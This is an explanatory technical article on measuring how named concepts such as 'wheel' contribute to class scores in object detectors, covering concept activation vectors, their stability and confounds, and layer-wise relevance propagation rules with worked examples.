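# Explaining how concepts contribute to object classes in detectors, with concept activation vectors and relevance propagation

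## What it means to ask how a concept contributes to a detection

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a list of the objects in it, each with a class name such as "car" and a rectangle marking its location. Concept-based explanation methods are used to find out which image features the network relies on to produce that list. In this literature, a *concept* is a property, part, material or object that people can name and point to in pictures, such as "wheel", "striped" or "surfboard".

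The *concept-to-class relation* is how much a concept raises or lowers the detector's score for a class, over many detections of that class. For example, "wheel" may raise the score for "car". It may also have no effect on the score, even if nearly every car in the photographs has wheels, because the network may use the windscreen and the outline instead.

Developers of automated driving took up the question because ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, recommends that people be able to inspect such systems, and European data protection and AI laws require transparency. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues at the automotive supplier Continental added in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) that researchers had designed most explanation methods for small classification tasks, whereas a driving system needs explanations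 of specific detections.

### What a detector puts out

An image classifier gives one set of class scores for the whole image, while a detector gives one for each of many candidate boxes. The detector described in *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) is still a convenient example, since concept studies were using it as late as 2024. Its smaller version takes an image of 300 by 300 pixels and lays six grids over it, the finest with 38 by 38 cells and the coarsest with a single cell. Each cell has four or six default boxes of fixed shapes, for a total of 8,732 boxes. For each box, the network computes a score for every class and four offsets that shift and resize the box to fit the object.

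The raw output is therefore a table with N rows and n + 4 columns, where N is the number of candidate boxes and n is the number of classes. The *class score* is the entry for one class and one candidate box before any filtering.

Most rows are useless, and several boxes usually cover the same car. SSD first removes boxes that score below 0.01. It then applies *non-maximum suppression* to each class separately. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than 0.45, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. Overlap is the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. If three boxes on one car overlap heavily and score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.60, SSD keeps only the first. It also keeps a box on the car parked behind if that box overlaps the first by only 0.2. SSD keeps at most 200 detections per image.

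Detectors score boxes before filtering them, so a box that the filter deletes still has a class score. For an object that the detector missed, Mikriukov and colleagues therefore found the raw box that fit the object best and explained that box's class score. Some detectors also compute an "objectness" score for whether a box holds any object. An explanation could start from that score too, though theirs started from the class scores.

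Some newer detectors do not need non-maximum suppression. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, June 2026) presents YOLO26, which by default outputs at most 300 detections without this step. An optional second branch works the older way, producing 8,400 candidates and then applying suppression, and is usually slightly more accurate. DETR and its successors, built on the transformer architecture, predict a set of objects directly and also skip suppression. According to Jocher and colleagues, most detectors built on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, still need it. All of these designs give each box class scores, so one can ask about wheels and cars in YOLO26 just as in SSD, but answers obtained on SSD may not hold for YOLO26.

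### Layers, channels and activations

The detector turns the image into the table of scores through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A *channel* is a grid over the image with a number in every cell that represents how strongly a certain pattern occurs there. For example, with a four by four grid over a photograph of a car from the side, a channel that responds to dark round shapes might have numbers close to zero everywhere except in the two cells of the bottom row that contain the wheels, where they might be 3.1 and 2.8. Another channel might have its high numbers higher up, at the windows. A layer is a stack of these grids, often several hundred deep, and all its numbers together are the *layer activations*, written a.

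Training determines which pattern each channel responds to, and many of these patterns have no name. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) looked for channels that match named concepts. They enlarged each channel's grid to the size of the image, kept only the cells in the top 0.5 per cent of that channel's values, and measured how well the remaining area overlapped with regions that people had labelled. In a network trained to classify objects, for example, they found a channel for bicycle wheels. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, while more channels in the late layers matched parts and whole objects. These networks were classifiers, but many object detectors, including SSD, are built on top of a classifier's layers.

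### Encoded, present, used

Asking whether "wheel" matters to "car" can mean asking whether the network *encodes* the concept "wheel", whether a wheel is *present* in the image, or whether the network *uses* the concept to detect cars.

A layer encodes the concept "wheel" if one can tell from its activations whether an image shows a wheel. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the label from the activations. (A *concept vector*, the direction in a layer's activations that stands for a concept, often comes from just such a classifier.) A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether the model depends on it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out. For *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a study of language models, researchers built a synthetic task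 in which a linguistic property occurred at random, unrelated to the right answer. The trained network had still picked up the property incidentally, and a probe could read it with accuracy well above chance.

Whether a concept is present depends on the image and the location within it. If long grass hides a car's wheels, the concept "wheel" is not present there, even if the network encodes wheels well. Location matters when a photograph shows a bicycle leaning against a car, because some of the visible wheels belong to the bicycle.

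A detector uses information about wheels to detect cars if its score for "car" would change were that information removed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the gap between represented and used information one of their principles, and recommend testing for use by removing or changing the information and observing the effect downstream. They find the same gap in human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only part of that activity predicts how people categorise. In vision networks, researchers first found channels that respond to a single concept, and later work showed that this selectivity is a poor guide to how much a channel matters for the task. Experiments that altered such channels showed that some do matter, so finding a channel that responds only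 to wheels doesn't establish whether the detector uses it.

A network can also keep information while cancelling part or most of its effect. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) studied image classifiers and language models, not detectors. Shu edited the background texture of photographs and followed the change through the network. In at least 248 of 444 photographs of pets, the channels with positive weights for the class and those with negative weights partly cancelled each other's response to the edit. In another classifier, damping a fixed group of 384 units increased the effect of the background edit on one comparison between classes and reduced it on another. These shifts were only around one or two ten-thousandths of a point of raw score, so the experiment is evidence about direction more than about size. Even so, a claim that a network uses some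 information is incomplete unless it names the class, because the same units can support "car" and count against "boat".

### Why activation does not show use

A channel's activation does not show whether a particular detection uses that channel. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of a horse and rider at a hurdle. The most active channels may belong to the horse, the rider, or something the network is not detecting. In the layers that all the boxes share, the network computes one set of activations for the whole image, so ranking the channels by activation gives the same list for the detection "horse" as for the detection "person". The same problem arises with several objects of one class. In YOLOv6, a detector from 2022, Dreyer and colleagues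 found a channel for the spotted skin of giraffes that was active on every giraffe in the picture, whichever one the explanation was about.

They also tested this in two detectors and two segmentation networks (which label pixels instead of drawing boxes) by setting channels to zero one after another. The score changed more when they started with the channels of highest *relevance*, the share of the class score that an attribution method assigns to each channel, than when they started with the most active ones.

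For the car beside the bicycle, a high number in the wheel channel is good evidence that a wheel is there, but it doesn't show whether the channel raises the score for "car", for "bicycle" or for neither. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of classifiers that recognise faked images, separates these questions by drawing two maps for each concept, one of where it occurs and one of how much each spot contributes to the classifier's decision.

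### What a heatmap leaves out

The common way to explain a single prediction is with a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its importance. Heatmaps need some adapting for detectors. For a photograph of two Labradors, a classifier gets one map and a detector gets one for each dog, as *ODSmoothGrad* (2023) illustrates. The explanation must also cover the position of each box as well as its class.

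Dreyer and colleagues observe that heatmaps for detection and segmentation often resemble the predicted box or mask, and so add little. If the heatmap for "car" covers the car, the viewer learns only that the car's pixels mattered. Even a sharper heatmap shows only where the evidence is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that correctly identifies a woodpecker, the northern flicker. The heatmap marks the head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether colour, shape or both mattered. Heatmaps for other birds also almost always mark the head or upper body.

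Warm pixels outside the box are even harder to interpret. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) treats them as superfluous, arguing that the box contains everything the classification needs. By that measure, one popular heatmap method for YOLO detectors did badly, with an average of 30.5 per cent of its "hot" pixels outside the boxes. But earlier experiments in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) suggested that detectors learn to use an object's surroundings. If so, some of those pixels correctly show what the network uses, and counting them as errors unfairly penalises the method.

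Naming the concept that a patch of colour represents gives a claim that one can check. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) gives an example from aerial photographs, in which a car may be only a few pixels across. Its explanation of one detected car uses a list of 73 concepts. Two of them, the road around the car and "white blurry shape on darker background", contribute strongly in favour of the class "vehicle", while four others, which are associated with aircraft or ships, count against it. To check the road's contribution, one can paint over the road and see whether the score drops. The model in that study is designed to base its predictions on a fixed list of concepts, whereas the methods in the following sections examine a detector already trained without one.

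### Local and global explanation

A *local* explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why this box on the silver car scored high for "car". A *global* explanation describes how the model works in general. Heatmaps are local, while a catalogue of what each channel responds to is global and doesn't show which channels contributed to the silver car's score.

Two methods for detectors connect the two levels. L-CRP, from Dreyer and colleagues, treats each channel as a concept and traces how much of one detection's score runs through it. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) developed global-to-local Concept Attribution (glCA) at Continental and describe it in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*. This method starts from a concept that the tester chooses. For example, it learns a concept vector for "wheel" from many labelled images, then measures how far the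 evidence for a single detection lies along that vector. Both methods rely on *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes a class score back through the network layer by layer. They explain one detection at a time, so a tester has to combine many results to describe how a concept relates to a class globally.

### COCO and Broden

Two image collections recur in this work. The detectors usually learned their classes from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014). It covers 91 types of object that a four-year-old would recognise, with 2.5 million labelled instances in 328,000 images. Paid workers outlined each object, and the boxes come from these outlines. A search for "dog" mostly returns portraits of dogs, so the team searched for pairs such as "dog + car" to find more cluttered scenes. The average image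 has 7.7 labelled objects, against 3.0 in ImageNet, the best-known collection for classifiers, so a detector has many chances to learn which objects tend to appear together.

COCO has no labels for parts, though Lin and colleagues mention faces, hands and wheels as useful future additions. The training images therefore contain many wheels, but none is labelled "wheel", so an experiment is needed to find out whether the concept contributes to a detector's output.

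The labels for such experiments come from Broden, which Bau and colleagues merged from five older collections. It contains over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, including 234 parts and 32 materials, as well as objects, scenes, textures and colours. Most labels are pixel masks, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. One pixel can carry several labels, so a spot on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Motzkus and colleagues used Broden's concepts to test two detectors, SSD and the slower two-stage Faster R-CNN. Both had been trained on COCO and not on Broden's images, but they detected COCO objects in those images well.

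## How a concept is represented inside a detector

To measure how much wheels contribute to the class "car", a tester must first locate the concept "wheel" in the layer activations. A single channel is often not enough, because it may respond to wheels, plates and clock faces, and the network may spread its response to wheels over many channels. glCA therefore uses a combination of channels.

A concept vector v records such a combination as a list of weights, one for each activation. The dot product v · a is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, and it should be higher for images that show the concept. Only the vector's direction matters, so researchers usually scale it to length 1. They compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

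### Three ways to compute the vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) and computed it with a classifier. The tester collects one set of images that show the concept and another set that don't, usually random photographs. The images need not come from the network's training data, and some of the original experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The tester runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. Training looks for weights v and an offset b such that

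v · a + b > 0 for images with the concept, and v · a + b < 0 for images without it.

The points where v · a + b equals zero form a plane between the two sets. The *classifier CAV* is the direction perpendicular to this plane, pointing towards the images with the concept. The classifier is usually a linear support vector machine, though logistic regression is also common. The support vector machine minimises the average of max(0, 1 − t(v · a + b)) plus a penalty on large weights, where the label t is +1 for images with the concept and −1 for the rest.

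The *pattern CAV* uses the same two sets of images. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, define it as the covariance of the activations and the label, divided by the variance of the label:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t).

This formula gives the best linear prediction of each activation from the label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activations. If the labels are 1 and 0 and a fraction p of the images show the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and the variance of the label is p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the variance cancels p(1 − p), so the pattern CAV is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it.

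Net2Vec, which Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2018, needs more detailed labels, namely masks that mark which pixels show the concept. It learns one weight per channel. In each cell (h, w) of the grid, it multiplies the channels by their weights, adds the results up and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

predicted mask(h, w) = σ(Σ v_c · a_c(h, w)), summed over the channels c.

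Training adjusts the weights until the predicted masks match the labelled ones as closely as possible. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) developed a closely related method in *Probing the Probes*. They shrink each labelled mask to the size of the layer's grid and minimise the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, averaged over all cells. Their basic version has a separate weight for every channel in every cell, and a variant shares one weight per channel across the grid, as Net2Vec does.

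### Why a good classifier can give the wrong direction

Suppose a layer has two channels, each averaged over the image to a single number. Channel 1 responds to wheels and glare, and channel 2 responds only to glare, by the same amount. The activations are then (s + g, g), where s is 1 if there is a wheel and 0 if not, and g is the strength of the glare. If g is 3 for strong glare and 1 for weak glare, images with wheels give (4, 3) and (2, 1), and images without wheels give (3, 3) and (1, 1).

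Channel 1 alone can't separate these images, because strong glare without a wheel gives 3 and weak glare with a wheel gives 2. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 gives 1 for both images with wheels and 0 for the others, so the best classifier has the direction (1, −1). The average activations are (3, 2) with wheels and (2, 2) without, so the pattern CAV is (1, 0).

Adding a wheel raises channel 1 by 1 and leaves channel 2 unchanged, while glare raises both channels equally. The classifier subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 to remove the glare, so its weights point along (1, −1). This direction is ideal for recognising wheels, but it is 45 degrees away from (1, 0), the change that a wheel makes to the activations. If the score for "car" were the sum of the two channels, adding a wheel would raise the score by 1, but a small step along (1, −1) would leave it unchanged.

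Pahde and colleagues worked out how far the classifier goes astray in a more general case. The shared noise moves the activations along the direction (sin τ, cos τ) with a variance of 1, and each channel also has independent noise with variance σ². Among the vectors that keep the two groups' averages equally far apart, the one with the least noise has the direction (1, w), where

w = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ).

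At 45 degrees and without independent noise, w is −1, as in the glare example. If σ² is 0.5, w is −0.5, because noise makes channel 2 less useful for cancelling the glare. The proof shows that logistic regression and, given enough images, support vector machines favour this direction over the true one.

The scale of each channel also affects a CAV. If the values in channel 1 were 1,000 times larger, a logistic regression without a penalty term would make that channel's weight 1,000 times smaller. A wheel's effect on the channel would be 1,000 times larger, and so would the channel's entry in the pattern CAV. Rescaling the channels beforehand reduces the problem, but users of CAVs often skip this step.

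The same study, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, looked for this divergence in real networks, all image classifiers. It used pairs of images with and without a concept, made, for example, by pasting a timestamp onto photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of hands, or swapping a body part of a synthetic bird. The difference in activations within each pair served as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the classifier VGG16, and for all three kinds of image, pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction than the vectors from support vector machines, although the support vector machines separated the images better. For the timestamp, the channels with the largest weights in the pattern CAV responded to timestamps, while channels with large weights in the classifier CAV responded to other things.

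This measure favors the pattern CAV, which is itself a difference of activations. It is still a sensible way to assess contributions, because it shows how adding the concept changes the layer. Pahde and colleagues suggest that a classifier CAV may be better for deciding whether an image contains a concept.

### Positions, layers and negative examples

Detector layers are often large. For example, a layer with 512 channels on a 38 by 38 grid has 739,328 activations. Kim and colleagues flatten such a layer into one long list, so the concept activation vector has one weight for each activation, and a wheel at the bottom left counts differently from one at the bottom right.

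A hundred training images are far too few to determine so many weights. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used 50 images with the concept and 50 without it for each of 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, a classifier. In every case, a plane separated the training images perfectly. Many other planes would have too, and which one is found depends on the training algorithm.

A common remedy is to average each channel over the grid, which leaves 512 numbers and 512 weights in the example. Mikriukov and colleagues call the result a 1D-CAV. Their 3D-CAV keeps every channel and position, while their 2D-CAV averages over the channels, leaving one value per position.

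Averaging over positions weakens the signal from small objects. A channel with values of 3.1 and 2.8 in two cells of a four by four grid, and zero elsewhere, averages only 0.37. Taking the highest value in the grid would avoid this, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect it to work well, though they did not try it. Averaging also discards the wheel's location during training, but the tester can recover it afterwards by applying the same 512 weights to each cell separately, which gives a map of where the concept occurs.

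The tester must also choose a layer, and a texture such as "striped" may need an earlier layer than a part such as "wheel". In some detectors, the choice also depends on which box is being explained. SSD, for example, predicts boxes from six grids in successive layers, so a vector in a late layer can't help explain a box predicted from an earlier, finer grid.

The negative examples affect the vector as much as the positive ones. If the wheel photographs show streets and the random photographs mostly don't, a classifier can separate them by detecting asphalt. Using street scenes without visible wheels as negative examples would make the contrast harder and more informative. Kim and colleagues also trained vectors for one concept against related ones, such as stripes against dots and meshes. The resulting vector represents what distinguishes stripes from those textures.

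Choosing negatives closer to the concept can also cause problems. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied medical concepts in a skin cancer classifier. With random images as negatives, the CAVs recognised these concepts with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised this to 60 to 75 per cent. But the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were then often more similar to each other than to any other vector, probably because they shared a set of negatives. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could support a meaningful explanation.

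### How stable the vectors are in detectors

Most of the evidence on detectors comes from the 2023 study by Mikriukov and colleagues. They tested three detectors trained on COCO (YOLOv5s, Faster R-CNN and SSD) and three classifiers for comparison. To find concepts for the detectors, they used an algorithm to group recurring activations in YOLOv5s into 30 candidates, then picked three that matched "head", "torso" and "legs". They saved 100 image patches for each concept and made each training image by pasting one to five patches onto random noise.

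They trained every vector 15 times from different starting conditions, with 80 examples per concept for training and 20 for testing. *Separability* is the average F1 score over these runs, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. *Consistency* is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from different runs. *Stability* is the product of the two, so it is high only when the vectors classify well and point in similar directions across runs.

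The table gives the highest stability that each kind of vector reached in any of the ten layers tested.

| Detector | Averaged over positions (1D) | Averaged over channels (2D) | Not averaged (3D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 0.915 | 0.399 | 0.626 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.647 |
| SSD | 0.909 | 0.567 | 0.712 |

Vectors averaged over positions performed best in all three detectors. The gap was widest in early layers. In the first layer tested in YOLOv5s, they scored 0.732, compared with 0.199 without averaging. Averaging over channels removed most of the ability to tell the concepts apart, which suggests that the detectors encode body parts more by which channels respond than by where they respond.

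A tester who measured only accuracy would have missed some of the instability. In the seventh layer of YOLOv5s, vectors computed without averaging separated the concepts with an F1 score of 0.941, but their consistency was only 0.664. After training one such vector, the tester would have seen an excellent classifier and not known that the next run would give a noticeably different direction.

The best layer for position-averaged vectors was the sixth of the ten in YOLOv5s and SSD, and the ninth in Faster R-CNN, so a layer that works for one detector may not work for another. More training images helped, but the gain from 60 to 80 was usually small. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 images per concept, and 60 where high stability is needed.

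They also tested whether small disturbances to the image change a concept's apparent effect. For 712 boxes in YOLOv5s, they measured how the class score responded to a small step along each of the three vectors, then compared this with the average response over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image. The effect had the same direction in both measurements in at least 91 per cent of cases in every layer. Its size was less stable, deviating on average by up to about 30 per cent in the early and middle layers and by 11 to 15 per cent in the last three.

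The experiment was narrow because it used only three body parts, pasted onto random noise. The images had no surroundings such as a street or sky, so the experiment could not show whether the vectors would pick these up in real photographs. The detectors are also dated, since YOLOv5 appeared in 2020.

### Variability and speed

Repeated runs differ partly because each draws a new set of random photographs as negatives. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proves how fast this variation shrinks as the number N of random images grows and the concept images stay fixed. Under mild conditions, the variance of the vector, summed over all its weights, falls in proportion to 1/N, so doubling the number of random images halves it. The main theorem concerns logistic regression, and the paper derives corresponding results for support vector machines and for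 the difference of means.

Experiments with 10 to 300 random images and 50 vectors at each setting confirmed the rate. The image networks included ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and further tests used language models, models that combine images and text, and tables of personal data. None of the networks was a detector. The number of random images needed depends on the network, the layer and the software settings, so a tester has to recalibrate it for each new detector. Scores that record only the direction of a concept's effect can keep fluctuating after the vector has settled.

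In Wenkmann and Garreau's comparison on tabular data, the difference of means gave the least variable vectors for a given amount of computing time, and they recommend it where a stable direction is the goal. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a similar method, *FastCAV*, to reduce computing time. It subtracts the average activation of all images, with and without the concept, from the average activation of the concept images. This gives a shorter vector with the same direction as the difference of means, and therefore as the pattern CAV. Computing it was on average 46.4 times faster than training a support vector machine, and up to 63.6 times faster. This makes it practical to study many concepts in many layers, including layers with more than a million activations.

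Schmalwasser and colleagues also give conditions under which their vector matches the one from a support vector machine. The main condition is that the activations within each group of images spread equally in all directions. The glare example violates this condition because glare moves both channels together, and the two vectors differ by 45 degrees.

It is less clear how often real networks behave like that example. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar vectors and led to comparable conclusions, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also measured a surprisingly high similarity between classifier and pattern CAVs. Pahde and colleagues, however, found marked differences for concepts they had added to the images. All three studies tested classifiers rather than detectors, so a tester who wants to know how much the choice of method matters in a detector has to compute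 both vectors and compare them.

A vector can be repeatable and still represent the wrong concept. If every wheel photograph shows a car parked in a street, adding random photographs will make the vector vary less between runs, but it will still represent a mixture of wheels, cars and streets.

### Vectors that track what accompanies a concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training vectors for a concept without any examples of the concept. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary classifier CAV, then searched images without horses until they found 50 that it misclassified as horse images. They trained a second vector using these 50 images as positive examples and ordinary images without horses as negative ones. They then tested how well both vectors recognised actual horses.

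Across 148 concepts in ResNet50, the ordinary vectors were right 81 per cent of the time on average, and those trained on mistakes were right 74 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Images generated to strongly activate the ordinary vector for "car" showed patches of road and vegetation.

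Some of this overlap may be harmless. A donkey that a classifier takes for a horse has a similar head, legs and coat, which a "horse" vector can reasonably respond to. The loss of accuracy on new backgrounds is harder to dismiss. When the researchers cut out the objects and placed them on random backgrounds, the accuracy of the classifier CAVs dropped from 83 to 55 per cent and that of the pattern CAVs from 80 to 54 per cent, close to guessing. Vectors trained on masks dropped only from 63 to 59 per cent. Pasted objects look unnatural, which may explain part of the loss, but the smaller drop for the mask-trained vectors suggests that much of it comes from removing the original background.

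Pattern CAVs can still include other concepts, because they only remove noise that is unrelated to the label. Suppose the layer with glare has a third channel that is 1 if the image shows a road and 0 otherwise. If three quarters of the images with wheels show a road, but only a quarter of those without, the difference of means gives the road channel a weight of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, half the wheel channel's weight of 1. A classifier could ignore the road channel, since channels 1 and 2 already separate the images perfectly.

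More data may not help the pattern CAV either. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show grass, the one horse on a beach barely changes the average, but a classifier can shift its plane to include it. In the experiments, classifier CAVs and mask-trained vectors became more accurate with more training images, while pattern CAVs did well with few images and then stopped improving. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore suggest pattern CAVs for small sets of examples, classifier CAVs for large ones, and mask-trained vectors for objects with labelled outlines. Mask-trained vectors have their own bias towards texture. For "car", they responded to shiny metal, while the classifier CAVs responded to wheels and road.

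These experiments don't show how serious the problem is in detectors. A detector learns from boxes drawn around objects, which might help it separate an object from its background. But if a tester takes wheel images from street scenes, those images will include the same objects that appear with wheels in the cluttered COCO photographs the detector was trained on.

### Checking a vector before using it

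The simplest way to check a concept vector is to sort images by their similarity to it and look at the top-ranked ones. Images that rank high without showing the concept reveal what else the vector encodes. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO" and found pinstripes at the top, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs.

The test with random backgrounds measures this, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose two further measures. One applies the weights cell by cell and calculates the fraction of the positive contributions that falls inside the concept's labelled outline. This fraction was 16 per cent for classifier CAVs, 14 per cent for pattern CAVs and 23 per cent for mask-trained vectors. Averaging over positions raised the values for classifier and pattern CAVs slightly, to 19 and 16 per cent.

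The other measure tests whether the activations move along the vector when the image is changed in ways that leave the concept intact, such as flipping it or removing its colours. If Δ is the change in activations, the score is 1 minus the average of |v · Δ| / ‖Δ‖, where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. All the methods scored above 0.9. A low score would show that a vector is poor, but these high scores are only weak evidence that the vectors are good, because a random direction in a space with 100,000 dimensions would also score close to 1.

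Nicolson and colleagues recommend checks for three other problems, one of which is that vectors for the same concept may not be *consistent across layers*. Vectors from two layers are consistent if adding each to its own layer's activations has the same effect on the later layer, and hence on the output. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires the computation between the layers to be linear, apart from a component that repeats periodically along the vector. A trained network is unlikely to meet this condition. For "striped" in a ResNet-50 classifier, the vectors from two layers matched better than random ones, but even a vector optimised to match left some error.

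The mismatch can reverse a conclusion. In a network trained on simple coloured shapes, vectors for "cross" recognised crosses with over 93 per cent accuracy in every layer tested. Yet for the class "solid red squares", crosses appeared to raise the score when measured with the vector from one layer and to lower it when measured with the vector from the next. The remedy is to compute vectors at several layers and trust results more when they agree.

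Another problem is *entanglement*, where the vector for one concept also responds to another. Nicolson and colleagues studied this by training networks on versions of the same artificial images. When colours and shapes occurred independently, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. They became slightly similar when only triangles could be red, and almost identical when every triangle was red and nothing else was. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the vector for "red" also represented "not blue".

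In the version where only triangles could be red, red appeared to support the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. But the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in its test images correctly, so it probably did not rely on red. The apparent effect came from the overlap between the vectors. Comparing the cosine similarities of all the concepts studied can reveal such overlaps. For "car", one would compare "wheel" with "road", "headlight" and "windscreen" before concluding that any one of them affects the score.

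A vector can also be *spatially dependent*, meaning that it represents a concept in only one part of the image. If all the training examples have stripes on the left, the vector will represent "stripes on the left". One can check for this by arranging the weights back into the layer's grid and calculating their norm in each cell. If the values are high on one side and near zero elsewhere, the vector barely depends on most of the image. In the skin cancer study, the vector for dark borders had its largest weights at the top. Randomly flipping the training images improved the vector's accuracy but hardly evened out the map of weights.

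A detector has to find cars anywhere in the picture, so a concept vector tied to one side would miss much of the evidence. Averaging over positions prevents this by giving every cell the same weights. The vector can still respond to the road, because the road's channel keeps its weight in every cell.

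## How relevance is traced back from a detected object

A concept vector gives the direction of "wheel" in a layer's activations. To find out whether a detection depends on wheels, a tester also needs to know how much each activation in that layer contributed to the class score. Both glCA and L-CRP use LRP to calculate these contributions. The Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin introduced LRP in 2015 with researchers from TU Berlin and the University of Oslo, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*.

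The detector first processes the image while the software stores the activations. LRP then assigns relevance to the output, usually equal to the class score, and passes it back layer by layer to the pixels. One backward pass gives a relevance value to every neuron, meaning every cell of every channel.

### The basic rule

In the forward pass, neuron i contributes z_ij to neuron j in the next layer. This contribution is the activation of neuron i times the weight of the connection. The contributions to neuron j add up to z_j. If neuron j has relevance R_j, it passes neuron i the share

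R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.

Most neurons feed several others, so the relevance of neuron i is the sum of the shares it receives:

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j.

Suppose three neurons respond to wheels, windscreens and aircraft wings respectively, and have activations of 2, 1 and 1. They feed two neurons, P and Q. The weights to P are 3, 2 and −4, so the contributions are 6, 2 and −4, which add up to P = 4. The weights to Q are 0.5, 3 and 0, so the contributions are 1, 3 and 0, which add up to Q = 4. If the score for "car" is P + 0.5 · Q = 6, then P has a relevance of 4 and Q has a relevance of 2.

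The wheel neuron receives 6/4 of P's relevance, which is 6, and 1/4 of Q's, which is 0.5, for a total of 6.5. The windscreen neuron receives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and the wing neuron receives −4. These three add up to 6, the class score. The total relevance is the same in every layer, a property called *conservation*, so one can read each value as part of the score.

Real layers also add a constant, the bias, to each sum, and the bias receives a share of the relevance. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that this technically violates conservation, because the bias has no earlier neurons to pass its share to. The original method counts each bias as an extra neuron so that the totals match.

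A bias can receive all of the relevance. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) discusses the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so an explanation that multiplies the gradient by the input attributes none of the output to x. The basic LRP rule also gives x no relevance, because ReLU(1 − 2) is zero and all of the relevance goes to the bias, the constant 1 outside the ReLU.

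### What the other rules change

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the wing neuron contributed −7.9 to P instead of −4, P would be only 0.1. The wheel neuron would then receive 60 times P's relevance, and the wing neuron −79 times.

The *epsilon rule* adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j.

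With ε = 0.1, the two factors would fall to 30 and −39.5. But ε is usually much smaller, such as 0.000001, so explanations of deep networks remain noisy, as Dreyer and colleagues note. A larger ε would also absorb more relevance.

The *gamma rule* gives extra weight to positive contributions. Writing z⁺ for a contribution with negative values replaced by zero, the rule is

R_i←j = (z_ij + γ · z⁺_ij) / (z_j + γ · Σ_i z⁺_ij) · R_j.

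A common setting is γ = 0.25. If z_j is negative, this denominator can come close to zero, so Dreyer and colleagues use a version that boosts the negative contributions in that case.

The *z-plus rule* drops negative contributions altogether, which is what the gamma rule approaches as γ grows:

R_i←j = z⁺_ij / Σ_i z⁺_ij · R_j.

The *alpha-1-beta-0 rule* belongs to a family of rules that weight positive contributions by α and negative ones by β. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count, so the rule amounts to the z-plus rule.

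The table applies these rules to the example with three neurons. The value of ε is unrealistically large to make its effect visible.

| Rule | Wheel | Windscreen | Wing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.5 | 3.5 | −4 | 6 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 5.2 | 2.8 | −3.2 | 4.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 5.5 | 3.2 | −2.7 | 6 |
| Z-plus or alpha-1-beta-0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 6 |

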